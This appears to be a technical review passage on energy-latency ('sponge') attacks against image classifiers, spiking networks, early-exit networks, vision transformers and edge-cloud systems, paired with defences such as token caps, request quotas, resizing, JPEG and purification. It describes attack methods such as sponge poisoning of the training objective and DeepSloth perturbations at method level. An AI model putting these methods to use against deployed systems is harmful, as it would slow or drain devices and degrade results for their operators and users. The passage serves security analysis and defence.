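Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, measured the share of non-zero activations in seven image classifiers. In ResNet-18, 59.2% of the values after ReLU were non-zero on ordinary photographs, so an attack could raise the share to at most 1.69 times that level. Their best attack reached 71.0%, or 1.20 times the ordinary level. Across the seven networks, the best attack on each raised the share by 10% to 20%. Energy use would rise by less, since part of the computation doesn't depend on how many values are zero.

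They also found that a nearly blank image works about as well as a carefully optimised one. The explanation lies in how three operations follow one another:

1. A convolution looks for small patterns such as edges. A plain surface has none, so its outputs all lie close to zero.
2. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts those outputs, using fixed numbers from training.
3. ReLU keeps the positive results and sets the rest to zero.

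An output x stays positive through the second step if it exceeds a threshold

θ = μ − β√(v + ε)/γ

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded in training, β and γ are the learned shift and scale (with γ positive), and ε is a small constant. In common networks, θ is more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.1. If a textured area gives outputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, 55% of them pass. If a plain area gives outputs from −0.05 to 0.05, all of them pass, and the hardware has no zeros to skip.

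The older methods took between 23 and 136 minutes to make one sponge example. Drawing pixels from a narrow range of random colours, or picking the plainest photographs from an existing collection, took almost no time. These images also worked across networks, since plain images act as sponge examples for most of them.

### Sparsity as a warning signal

Gu and colleagues list activation-sparsity monitoring as a warning signal for sponge inputs that takes little compute, and cite the work of Müller and Quiring. The monitor would measure the share of non-zero activations in each inference and raise an alarm when it is unusually high. Müller and Quiring did not test such a monitor, and their results suggest that it would often raise false alarms. Pictures of the sky or underwater life are plain enough to raise the share without any attacker, so a drone's camera would probably set off the alarm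 whenever it pointed upwards.

Checking whether an image is plain would not separate ordinary plain images from sponge examples, because the sponge examples are plain too. Retraining may be more useful for a camera that mostly films plain scenes. Müller and Quiring fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 2,510 plain images and increased its sparsity on similar images by an average of 4.5%.

### Spiking networks have more to lose

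In a spiking neural network, neurons send brief signals only when their input has built up past a threshold. On chips designed for these networks, a neuron that stays silent uses almost no energy. Designers choose them for battery-powered sensors, including event cameras, which report changes in brightness instead of full frames. The energy per inference is roughly

number of synaptic operations × energy per operation

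A synaptic operation is the delivery of one spike to one connected neuron, and on Intel's Loihi-1 chip it takes 23.6 picojoules.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks, two for event-camera recordings and one for sound. Perturbations made separately for each input raised the number of operations to between 1.5 and 2.6 times normal, and the predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs. A single fixed pattern, applied to every input, raised the number to only 1.09 to 1.24 times normal. The fixed pattern is more practical because it takes about a minute to compute and an attacker could deliver it through tampered sensor software or perhaps a fixed light in front of the camera. Both attacks assume that the attacker has the network's weights. The researchers calculated the energy figures from the chip's published specification and did not measure energy use on the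 chip.

The effect on a battery also depends on what else the device powers. If inference uses a share f of the energy and the attack multiplies it by A, the battery lasts

1 / (1 + f(A − 1))

of its normal time. With f at one half, the strongest fixed pattern leaves 89% of the battery life and the strongest separate perturbation leaves 56%.

Both attacks aim to keep decision time about the same, so a time limit would not help much, but a limit on operations might. The network's answer at any moment is the class whose output neuron has spiked most often, so the software could stop at, say, 1.3 times the normal number of operations and return the leading class. That would cap the energy used and still give an answer, though it could change the answer on inputs that need more spikes.

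### Models that are costly on every input

An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need special inputs. In sponge poisoning, the attacker changes the training objective from the usual error L to

L − λE

where E estimates the number of non-zero values inside the network and λ sets how much they count. Training then rewards accurate answers that leave few zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the result as a model that uses more energy with no noticeable loss of accuracy. A guard that drops expensive inputs is of little use here, because every input is expensive.

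Pruning, which removes the least important weights or neurons, can restore some of the zeros. Gu and colleagues report that it cut a poisoned model's energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) ran the underlying experiments in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, pruning 10% to 50% of each model. Removing just 10% of the neurons lowered energy use and delay considerably at similar accuracy, but heavier pruning made the models less accurate.

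These results are weak evidence for vision systems. Hasan and colleagues tested small models that recognise human activity from motion sensors, run on a desktop computer. Some energy readings were almost zero, which they attribute to the limited precision of their measuring software. Pruning also reduced the energy use of the unpoisoned models, so part of the saving comes from ordinary compression.

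*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) tested a different repair on image classifiers, in which the owner trains the poisoned model a little further with an objective that rewards zero activations instead of penalising them. This lowered energy use, but too strong a reward can leave some neurons that output zero for every image and contribute nothing to the model.

### Setting a cut-off from normal costs

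An operator can set an alarm threshold by measuring the time or energy used on many clean frames and choosing a value that few of them exceed. TrackShield uses the 99th percentile for its matching limits. That is far too low for an alarm on a video stream, because a camera at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and a 1% false alarm rate would mean 1,080 false alarms.

| Clean frames below the cut-off | False alarms per hour | False alarms per day |
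|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,080 | 25,920 |
| 99.9% | 108 | 2,592 |
| 99.99% | 10.8 | 259 |
| 99.9999% | 0.11 | 2.6 |

To collect 100 clean frames above the 99.99% cut-off, the operator must record a million frames, which takes more than nine hours at 30 frames per second. The recording must also include the busiest conditions, because a cut-off estimated from an empty street may not hold at rush hour.

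Requiring several expensive frames in a row is a cheaper way to reduce false alarms. If 1% of frames exceed the cut-off independently, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, or about 2.6 times a day. Real frames are not independent, because a crowd or a hot processor affects many in succession. If half of all expensive frames are followed by another, the share of frames that complete a run of three is

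0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

which is 270 an hour. The operator should therefore count runs in real recordings instead of multiplying probabilities.

The limit that stops the work is set separately, based on the deadline. If a frame is due in 33.3 ms, the longest step after a check takes 2 ms, and the fallback takes another 2 ms, the guard must act by 29.3 ms. If more than a handful of clean frames take longer than that, the system is too slow for its deadline even without an attacker, and raising the limit would only make the results late.

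Energy needs a longer measuring period. Short inferences can fall below the precision of the measuring software, as they did for Hasan and colleagues, and a 9% increase from a fixed pattern would disappear in the normal variation between frames. An average over many frames can reveal it. Suppose the energy of single frames varies by 20% around its mean. Over 900 independent frames, or 30 seconds of video, the average varies by only

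20% / √900 ≈ 0.7%

so a 9% rise stands out. With real video the average also moves with the scene, and the operator would have to compare it with the same place at a similar time of day.

Sponge poisoning defeats this method if the operator measures normal running time and energy use after the attack. The poisoned model's measurements then become the baseline, and no cut-off derived from them will trigger an alarm. Comparing the model with a trusted model of the same architecture, on the same images and hardware, would reveal the difference before deployment.

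## Controls on early exits and other input-dependent computation

A detector interrupted partway through a frame often has no result to return. A classifier with early exits is easier to stop because every exit produces a complete prediction. Its operator can choose among several kinds of limit, which differ in how much computation an attacker can still cause.

### How an image leaves early

Each early exit turns the features computed so far into a probability p for each class. Under the usual confidence rule, the network stops at exit i if

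max p ≥ Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the threshold for that exit. Some networks use entropy instead:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when one class has most of the probability, so these networks stop when H falls below a threshold. With ten classes, an exit that assigns 95% to "ship" and splits the rest evenly has a confidence of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.31. An exit that assigns 10% to every class has the lowest possible confidence, 0.10, and the highest possible entropy, 2.30.

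Suppose a network has four exits, which cost 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a full run, and normal images leave in shares of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%. The mean cost is

0.60 × 25 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.12 × 75 + 0.08 × 100 = 42%

A device that can handle at most 100 normal images a second can therefore handle only 42 if an attack sends every image to the last exit. If the attacker controls only one image in ten, the mean computation per image is 47.8% of a full run, and the device can handle 88 images a second.

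### How DeepSloth closes the exits

*A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepSloth, which changes an image's pixels so that every exit gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes. Attacks that aim only for a wrong answer usually make the network confident in that answer instead. One such attack cut a VGG-16 network's accuracy to 10%, but images exited earlier than normal.

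DeepSloth measures how far each exit's output is from equal probabilities, adds up these distances for every exit except the last, and adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce the total. No colour value changes by more than about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

To compare networks, Hong and colleagues plot the share of images that have exited against the share of the full network's computation used so far. The area under this curve is the network's efficacy. If the curve rises in steps, the area is 1 minus the mean share of computation used per image, which gives 0.58 for the example above and 0 if every image runs through the whole network. They join the points with straight lines instead, which gives somewhat higher values.

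DeepSloth reduced efficacy by 90% to 100% on the networks tested. The table shows the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The stricter thresholds allow early exits to reduce the network's accuracy by up to 5%, and the looser ones by up to 15%.

| Thresholds | Clean accuracy | Efficacy, no attack | Efficacy, separate perturbation per image | Efficacy, universal perturbation |
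|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 88% | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Looser | 79% | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

A fall from 0.77 to 0.01 means roughly four times as much computation. Looser thresholds protected the network well against the universal perturbation but lowered clean accuracy by nine points, and they did almost nothing against perturbations made for each image.

The basic attack also cut accuracy to 13%, which an operator might notice. A version that favoured the correct class kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02, so a drop in accuracy is an unreliable sign of an attack here too.

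DeepSloth also transfers between models better than the attacks on NMS do. Perturbations that Hong and colleagues made on MSDNet, a network designed for early exits, lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.63, although perturbations made on VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet. Perturbations made on a substitute model trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, also lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63. An attacker without the model's weights can therefore remove some, but far from all, of the computational savings.

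### What each control guarantees

On the example device, a full run takes about 24 ms and each quarter of it takes about 6 ms. The table compares the possible controls when an attacker chooses every image and can defeat any rule that depends on the image.

| Control | Most computation for one image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule alone | 100% | 42 |
| Maximum depth of 75% | 75% | 56 |
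| Maximum depth of 50% | 50% | 84 |
| Deadline of 15 ms per image | Whatever fits in 15 ms | At least 66 |
| Batch budget, averaging 50% per image | 100% | 84 |
| Two exits must agree | 100% | 42 |
| Learned exit schedule | 100% | 42 |

A maximum depth of 75% disables the last exit. The 8% of normal images that would have used it get the third exit's answer instead, which will often be the same. With a maximum depth of 50%, 20% of normal images get their answer from an earlier exit than they would have used. The operator can measure the loss in accuracy on clean images before deployment, and an attacker can't raise the limit.

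A deadline makes the network return its current best answer when time runs out. Because the network produces answers only at its exits, the software must not start a step that it can't finish in time. On the example device, two steps fit into 15 ms, but only one fits if heat makes each step take 30% longer. A deadline therefore keeps the timing steady but lets the quality of the answers vary. With a maximum depth, heat changes the timing instead of the quality.

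A batch budget limits the total computation for a group of images, so a few difficult images can still use the whole network. Attacked images can also take computation from clean ones. For example, a batch of 100 images might have a budget of 50 full runs and include 25 attacked images. Running every image to the first exit uses half the budget. If the software then prioritises images with the least confident predictions, the attacked ones use another 18.75 full runs. That leaves 6.25 for the 75 clean images, which would normally use 12.75 after the first exit. Dividing the budget equally between senders would stop an attacker from using other senders' shares, provided that each sender has only one identity.

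An agreement rule stops once several exits predict the same class. It sets no upper limit on computation, because an attacker can try to make the exits disagree. It also uses more computation on normal images, since none can stop before the second exit. In the example, mean computation would be at least 57% of the full network's, and the device would handle at most 74 normal images a second. DeepSloth might work poorly against a rule that ignored confidence, because an exit still predicts a class when its probabilities are nearly equal, but an attacker who knew the rule would change the attack's objective.

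A learned schedule uses a small trained network to decide how far through the model each image should go. It can save computation on normal images, but an attacker who has its weights can optimise against it as easily as against a threshold. Tests on vision transformers and on SkipNet, a network that learns which blocks to skip, support this concern. When Hong and colleagues gave SkipNet images made to attack MSDNet, its average computational saving fell from about 50% to 32%.

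Hong and colleagues tested the confidence and entropy rules under attack. They also tested adversarial training, which recovered only part of the savings. They did not test a maximum depth, a deadline, a batch budget or an agreement rule. The limits in the table follow from arithmetic, but the accuracy of a depth-limited network under DeepSloth is still an open question.

They also suggest flagging users whose images skip the early exits unusually often. In the example, an average of 8 in 100 normal images reach the last exit, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A user with 20 would stand out clearly, but so would an honest user whose camera films at night. An attacker who controls one in ten of a user's images would produce about 17, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation across thousands of users.

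### Vision transformers that drop tokens

A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, or tokens. Every token exchanges information with every other, in a series of blocks, so dropping tokens early saves a lot of arithmetic. Three common methods decide which tokens to drop in different ways:

- A-ViT gives each token a score in every block and drops the token once its scores add up to nearly 1. A token that scores 0.3 per block leaves after four blocks, while one that scores 0.05 stays for all twelve.
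- AdaViT adds a small decision network to each block, which chooses the tokens and parts of the block to use.
- ATS samples tokens in proportion to their importance and merges repeated picks. If one token dominates, most picks land on it and few tokens survive. If all tokens are equally important, every one survives.

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked all three. Their perturbations lower A-ViT's scores, push AdaViT's decisions towards "keep" and even out token importance in ATS, and are designed to preserve the predicted class. They change colour values by up to 16 of 255 levels, twice DeepSloth's limit.

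They also tested capping the number of active tokens in each block at the average measured on a separate set of clean images. When an image exceeded the cap, the software dropped either the least significant tokens or random ones. The table gives billions of arithmetic operations per image for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that needs 4.6 billion if it keeps every token.

| Condition | ATS | AdaViT | A-ViT |
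|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.09 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| Universal perturbation | 3.31 | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| Separate perturbation per image | 4.20 | 3.27 | 4.60 |
| Same attack, cap drops least significant tokens | 3.17 | 2.36 | 3.95 |
| Same attack, cap drops random tokens | 3.04 | 2.16 | 3.57 |

The attack increased the number of operations for ATS by 36%, from 3.09 to 4.20 billion. Yehezkel and colleagues give the increase as 74% in their introduction, but that figure is the share of the savings that the attack removed.

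AdaViT resisted the separate perturbations best, partly because three of its blocks never used any tokens, even on clean images. The attack couldn't switch those blocks on, so they acted as an unintended fixed limit.

The cap removed most of the extra computation. Dropping the least significant tokens raised accuracy on clean images by 0 to 0.3 percentage points. Dropping tokens at random lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points but reduced computation under attack further.

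With the first version of the cap, A-ViT's total reached 3.95 billion, although it should not exceed the clean average of 3.57 billion if no block processes more tokens than it does on an average clean image. Either the separate set of images had higher token counts or the software did not enforce the limit strictly. An operator should therefore test the cap with an input designed to make the model keep every token.

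Yehezkel and colleagues did not report an attack adapted to the cap, or the model's accuracy on attacked images once the cap had removed tokens. An adaptive attack couldn't push the computation past a strict cap, but it could make background tokens look more significant than the object's tokens. The cap would then remove the object's tokens, much as phantom boxes can displace real ones from a capped list.

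### When dropping tokens saves no time

These operation counts are a poor guide to running time. As tested, AdaViT and A-ViT set unwanted tokens to zero but still processed them, so neither the savings nor the attack changed the load on the GPU. Only ATS removed tokens from the computation.

On an RTX 3090, ATS took 12.8 ms per clean image and 13.8 ms under attack. The same transformer without ATS took 10.9 ms, because choosing which tokens to keep took more time than dropping the others saved. This fits a warning in the survey by Gu and colleagues that an attack can make an adaptive model use more resources than the fixed version. An operator with this card who cares only about speed would do better to switch ATS off, which makes the model faster on every image and removes the mechanism the attack exploits.

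The reason to use ATS on that card is that it saves energy, reducing use from 3,020 to 2,663 millijoules per clean image. The attack raised energy use by 72%, to 4,595 millijoules, but running time by only 8%. A time limit would probably miss such an attack. However, a perturbation twice as strong kept more tokens active yet raised energy use by only 25%, so the 72% figure may partly reflect measurement error.

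### A patch that works on every image

Perturbations made for individual images took 11 to 22 seconds each, which is too slow for live video. *SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani et al., 2024) instead used a universal patch, a small square that the attacker optimises once and pastes onto any image. The patch measures 64 × 64 pixels and covers 16 of the 196 tokens, according to the paper's supplement. It removed nearly all of A-ViT's savings.

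Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, measured both attacks by the share of the savings each removed. The patch removed 100% for A-ViT, 60% for ATS and 40% for AdaViT, while separate perturbations removed 100%, 73% and 43%. The patch was therefore only slightly weaker, but it lowered accuracy by more than 76 points in each case, compared with at most 1.2 points for separate perturbations.

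A patch can remove a model's computational savings without destroying its accuracy. Yehezkel and colleagues made one that removed all of A-ViT's savings and left accuracy at 71%, compared with 93% on clean images. Their patches for ATS and AdaViT reduced accuracy to 20% or less. They tested the patches digitally and in a fixed position, so the results don't show that a printed patch would work in front of a camera.

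SlowFormer tested retraining as a defence but did not test a token cap. A cap should work against a patch as it does against other perturbations, because it limits the number of active tokens regardless of what activated them. Goyal and colleagues point out that no existing defence has a certified bound on how far an attack can raise the number of tokens. A strictly enforced cap would provide that bound, though not one on energy or running time.

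Even without a cap, an attack can raise energy consumption only to the network's maximum, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025). Operators can still meet the deadline if they size the hardware for the ordinary transformer plus the overhead of choosing tokens, but they may miss it if they have counted on the average saving.

### When uncertain images go to the cloud

Some systems put the first exit on a camera and the rest of the network on a server. The camera uses the first exit's prediction if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the image to the server. Hong and colleagues tested this arrangement with MSDNet. On CIFAR-10, the camera normally sent 5% of images, and the average delay was 0.5 ms. The DeepSloth attack raised these figures to 96% and about 11 ms. Making each perturbation took only about 2 ms on a data-centre GPU, since the attack had to defeat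 just one exit.

On CIFAR-10, the delay rose about twentyfold. The paper summarises the effect as a 1.5-fold to 5-fold increase in latency, but those factors compare the added delay with the attacker's computing time.

In that test, an attacked image delayed only its own answer. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when many clients share the server. The system ran a small network on a Jetson board in 1.30 ms and a larger one on an A100 data-centre GPU in 27.4 ms. The board sent an image to the cloud if the two highest class probabilities differed by less than 0.72. It sent about 46% of CIFAR-100 images. The combined system was about 90% accurate, compared with 74% for the small network alone.

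The GateDrain attack narrows the gap between the scores of the top two classes. It increases the computation used by each request the attacker already sends, so it needs no extra requests.

| Attacker's method | Images sent to the cloud |
|---|---|
| No attack | 46% |
| Full access to the small network | 99.9% |
| Perturbation made on a different network | 69% |
| Up to 30 random changes, watching only where each image goes | 89% |
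| Universal perturbation | 79% |

An attacker who can choose the images needs no perturbation at all. Since 46% of ordinary images already go to the cloud, the chance of finding at least one among eight random images is

1 − 0.54⁸ ≈ 99%

A filter that looks for tampered pixels can't stop this, which is a strong reason to limit the requests themselves.

### How twice the work becomes ten times the delay

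The A100 can process 36.5 images a second. With 50 requests a second from all clients, the normal load is 50 × 0.46 = 23 images, or 63% of capacity. If half the requests come from an attacker who sends everything to the cloud, the load becomes

25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5

The server then has no spare capacity, and the queue stays nearly full. The 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests rose from 166 ms to about 1.74 seconds.

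That figure mostly reflects the length of the queue. The server holds up to 64 requests, and 64 × 27.4 ms is 1.75 seconds. With a shorter queue, the maximum wait would fall but the server would refuse more requests.

The tenfold increase also depends on the system already being fairly busy. At 30 requests a second, the delay rose by a factor of only 1.6, and at 40 by a factor of 2.7. Gu and colleagues measured processing times on the real GPU, but they simulated the queue and left out network delays.

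### Quotas on cloud requests

Their defence, Bounded Escalation, decides whether to admit each request after the small network has asked for help. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. A client whose request it refuses still gets the small network's answer. The defence has four parts:

1. A per-source quota. Each client can save up five requests and earns 0.69 more per second, 1.5 times the normal rate. Over a minute, it can send about 46 images to the cloud, compared with about 28 normally.
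2. Reserved places. Clients that haven't logged in can join the queue only while it holds fewer than 32 requests.
3. Priority. The server takes waiting requests from logged-in clients first.
4. An optional global quota. All other clients together can save up 20 requests and earn 14.95 more per second.

The per-source quota fails if an attacker creates many identities. In the main test, 250 false identities each sent one cloud request every ten seconds, well below the quota, but together they sent 25 a second. The table shows the delays for legitimate requests that reached the cloud. Of the 25 legitimate clients, 12 were logged in.

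| Defence | Logged-in clients, 99th percentile | All legitimate clients, 99th percentile | Refused requests from legitimate clients not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Per-source quota only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved places only | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| First three parts | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
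| All four parts | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Giving logged-in clients priority is enough to protect them, but it makes everyone else wait far longer than with no defence. Only the global quota brings the overall delay down to 85 ms, but it raises refusals from 2.8% to 52.1%.

The 13 legitimate clients together send about 6 cloud requests a second, and the attacker sends 25. The quota admits 14.95 of these 31 requests, or 48%, and applies equally to both groups, so it refuses about 52% of each group's requests. An operator can use the same calculation to predict the refusal rate for any quota and expected attack.

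These refusals reduce accuracy because the small network handles those requests instead. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for all legitimate requests falls from 89.7% to 85.5%. They calculated this from the two networks' results on clean images and did not run the defended system end to end. Logged-in clients lose almost no accuracy, so other legitimate clients must lose about 8 percentage points.

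The quota of 14.95 is stricter than the server's capacity requires. Logged-in clients send about 5.5 requests a second, so the server runs at 56% of capacity while refusing half the requests from other clients. With a quota of 26, refusals fell to 17%, but the queue grew longer. With a quota of 32, they fell to 3%, but the overall delay returned to about 1.5 seconds. The right quota depends on how much delay is acceptable for the application.

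A global quota with no other controls performed almost as well overall, with a delay of 94 ms and 52% of requests refused. The defence's other controls matter mainly when the operator loosens the quota. At 32 requests a second, the delay for logged-in clients, again at the 99th percentile, was 76 ms with the full defence and 1,623 ms with the global quota alone.

Gu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the quotas. These attackers spread their requests over as many as 2,500 identities, kept each identity just below its limit, or sent requests in bursts. None of these tactics raised the attacker's share of the server's work above 59%, and delays for logged-in clients stayed below 90 ms.

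Even when nobody attacked, the defence refused about 1.2% of cloud requests, and clients who hadn't logged in waited up to 260 ms at the 99th percentile, compared with 166 ms for all clients without the defence. It suits a service whose important cameras can log in. In a public service with mostly anonymous users, much of the harm from an attack would fall on those users.

If an attacker has tampered with someone else's camera, a quota that refuses the attacked images and sends them back to the small network protects other clients from the delay, but the camera's owner will usually get a wrong answer. The small network's accuracy fell from 73% to 29% on attacked images, while a separately trained cloud network still classified 82% of them correctly.

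## Filtering and transforming the input

Before the model runs, some input filters reject images that look suspicious, while others transform every image to weaken any perturbation it may carry. If a transformation works, it reduces the extra work the attack causes, and the detector also finds more of the real objects that the attack made it miss. A quota or a cap limits the work too, but the model still receives the attacked image and often gets it wrong.

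### Rejecting suspicious images

A rejection filter misses some attacked images and rejects some clean ones. When attacks are rare, most of the images it rejects are clean, even if the filter is accurate.

Suppose a service receives a million images a day, including 100 from an attacker. Its filter flags 99% of the attacker's images and 1% of the clean ones:

0.99 × 100 = 99 attacked images

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 clean images

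Fewer than one in a hundred flagged images comes from the attacker. The strongest Groundswell setting adds 26 ms per attacked image. At that rate, discarding the flagged images each day saves about 2.6 seconds of processing but loses the results for 9,999 clean images. For half the flagged images to be attacks, the filter could flag only about one clean image in 10,000.

False alarms matter less when an attacker controls a camera's whole stream, because a long run of alarms is then strong evidence of an attack. But discarding every flagged frame leaves the camera with no detections. The warning about safety fallbacks in the survey by Gu and colleagues applies here, because an attacker can trigger the filter on purpose. A safer response is to process flagged images with a smaller model or a tighter cap on candidate boxes, so a false alarm reduces accuracy but doesn't discard the whole result.

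The filter also has to finish before the compute-intensive step begins. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) presents a latency attack on cooperative perception, in which vehicles combine their sensor data. It notes that existing defences against false detections need the detection results, so they can't help when the attack delays those results.

Attackers can also optimise their images to evade input filters. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on language models, ReasoningBomb, that got past an input filter 99.8% of the time. Their survey lists no comparable test of a filter that rejects images before they reach an object detector.

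### Resizing the image by a random amount

A transformation raises no false alarms, but every clean image goes through it too. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) proposed one of the simplest in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, which multiplies the height of each image by a random factor and leaves the width unchanged. A perturbation depends on exact pixel values in exact places, and resizing changes both by blending neighbouring pixels and shifting the pattern relative to the detector's grid.

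The paper also introduces a refined Phantom Sponges attack, which directly reduces the overlap between boxes instead of only shrinking them. The refined attack doesn't always slow the detector more than the original does. On YOLOv5-large, its strongest setting raised NMS time to 11.2 ms, compared with 13.1 ms for the original attack, but the detector still found 42% of the original objects instead of 29%.

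The table shows the resizing defence against that setting of the refined attack. The tests used driving images and desktop GPUs.

| Condition | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Whole frame | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no resizing | 125 | 1.1 ms | 17.8 ms | 100% |
| Attack, no resizing | 14,061 | 11.2 ms | 28.4 ms | 41.5% |
| Attack, height × 0.65 to 0.8 | 569 | 1.1 ms | 17.8 ms | 75.8% |
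| Attack, height × 0.8 to 0.95 | 3,882 | 1.8 ms | 18.8 ms | 70.2% |
| Attack, height × 1.05 to 1.2 | 8,393 | 3.3 ms | 20.5 ms | 49.8% |
| Attack, height × 1.2 to 1.35 | 7,147 | 3.1 ms | 19.9 ms | 47.0% |

Shrinking the image the most cut NMS time by 90.18%, from 11.2 to 1.1 ms. Processing the whole frame became only 37% faster, because the network takes up most of that time. The attacked frame met a 33.3 ms deadline on this hardware even without the defence, so the main practical benefit in this test was recovering objects. Enlarging the image helped much less.

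Shrinking also lowers the number of boxes a detector can propose. If the network processes an image 640 pixels wide and 416 high, which is 0.65 times the usual height, its three grids have

80 × 52 + 40 × 26 + 20 × 13 = 5,460 cells

Multiplying the height of a 640 × 640 image by 0.65 reduces the maximum number of boxes YOLOv5 can propose from 25,200 to 16,380 and cuts the worst-case number of comparisons by 58%. Multiplying the height by 1.35 raises the maximum to 34,020 boxes. If the software pads or stretches every image back to 640 × 640 before detection, the maximum stays at 25,200.

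This lower ceiling explains only a small part of the result. It removes at most 35% of the possible boxes, while the number entering NMS fell by 96%. Schoof and colleagues suggest that shrinking makes boxes overlap more, so that NMS discards them sooner. That can't explain the fall either, because they counted the boxes before NMS. So most of the benefit probably comes from disrupting the perturbation.

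### What resizing does to clean images and small objects

Schoof and colleagues did not test the defence on clean images, but a few of their attacks failed, and those runs can serve as a rough substitute. In them, about 80 to 110 boxes entered NMS and the detector found 98% to 99% of the original objects without resizing. Shrinking the images reduced that share to between 84% and 92%, and enlarging them reduced it to between 65% and 85%. These percentages are relative to the detector's own earlier output, not labelled objects, so some of the lost detections may have been wrong.

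The paper doesn't separate small objects from large ones, but shrinking probably hurts detection of small objects most. At a factor of 0.65, a pedestrian 20 pixels tall becomes 13 pixels tall, and someone 40 m away appears as short as someone 62 m away would in the original image. The detector's finest grid has cells 8 pixels wide, so it has little detail to work with at that size.

An operator could use a milder range, such as 0.8 to 0.95. In the main test, this still cut NMS time by 84% but let through nearly seven times as many boxes as the stronger range. The right range depends on how far away the system has to detect objects. The operator can measure the loss on labelled clean images, grouped by object size.

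### JPEG compression

JPEG compression can remove faint pixel changes because it rounds away fine detail. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes. This description is called the discrete cosine transform. JPEG then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

q × round(c/q)

Suppose compression rounds a pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of a step size, here 20. A strength of 43 rounds to 40. If an attack raises the strength to 49, it still rounds to 40 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 51, it rounds to 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20 in the compressed image. Larger steps remove stronger perturbations but also more of the real image.

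*Latency NMS Attacks*, which found that these attacks had little practical effect, included JPEG compression in its EVADE tests as a form of processing that many camera systems already use. According to Gu and colleagues, the four attacks left 152 to 300 boxes after NMS on YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, without JPEG. With JPEG, the count returned to the clean level for three attacks, but Overload still left 55 boxes. The results were less consistent on other models, and on YOLOv12n, for example, Daedalus left 64 boxes even with JPEG.

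Compression protects the model only if it happens after the attacker has changed the image. A camera's JPEG compression can weaken a pattern on a poster in front of the lens, but it does nothing about changes an attacker makes to the video feed afterwards. An operator who relies on this defence should therefore compress the image immediately before it reaches the model, even if the camera has already compressed it.

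### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

PDM-Pure is a purifier, a program that tries to rebuild a clean version of an image. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Diffusion-based purifiers generally add enough noise to mask the perturbation, then remove it in stages so that the network fills in plausible image content.

In EVADE, Gu and colleagues tested PDM-Pure against the same four attacks. It reduced the number of boxes on YOLOv8n to 5 for every attack, the same number as on clean images with the defence applied. On YOLOv12n and the much larger YOLOv8x, 4 or 5 boxes remained. PDM-Pure was therefore more consistent than JPEG, though it was not designed to counter latency attacks.

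Like the counts for the detection limit in the same study, these counts come from the end of NMS. They are better evidence, though, because a purifier changes the image before the detector proposes any boxes, so fewer boxes probably entered NMS as well.

The counts don't show whether PDM-Pure is fast enough for live video. A purifier that removes noise in K stages, each taking t ms, adds about K × t ms to every frame. If the detector takes 15 ms on a clean frame and the deadline is 33.3 ms, the purifier has about 18 ms. With 20 stages, each one would have to finish in about 0.9 ms, far less than the detector takes.

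If a purifier takes longer than the 26 ms delay that Groundswell's attack adds, it slows every frame more than the attack would have, even when nobody is attacking. PDM-Pure could suit stored footage, where a delay of seconds does little harm, but an operator should time it on the actual device before considering it for a car.

### DefQ and the early exits

JPEG's rounding steps are designed around what people notice in a picture. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DefQ*, chose the steps to remove DeepSloth's perturbations, which stop images from leaving a network at its early exits. They built the table of steps as follows:

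1. Take a set of clean images and make a DeepSloth version of each.
2. Cut both versions into 8 × 8 blocks and compute the strengths of the 64 patterns.
3. Measure how much the attack changes each pattern on average.
4. Scale these averages to steps between 20 and 60.

DeepSloth barely changed the smoothest patterns in an image and made its largest changes to those midway between the smoothest and the finest. DefQ can therefore round these middle patterns coarsely while keeping more of the image's overall shapes.

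The researchers tested DefQ on CIFAR-10 with three networks. On VGG-16, which had 14 early exits, more than 85% of attacked images took one of the first ten exits after DefQ processed them. Without DefQ, most went through the whole network. Gu and colleagues give the 85% figure for all three networks, but Qiu and colleagues report it only for VGG-16.

Early exits save the most computation when images leave at the first few exits, and DefQ only partly restored these early departures. The table shows results for the stricter exit thresholds and the strongest form of DeepSloth tested. Efficacy, a measure from the DeepSloth paper, is 1 when images leave almost immediately and 0 when they all run through the whole network.

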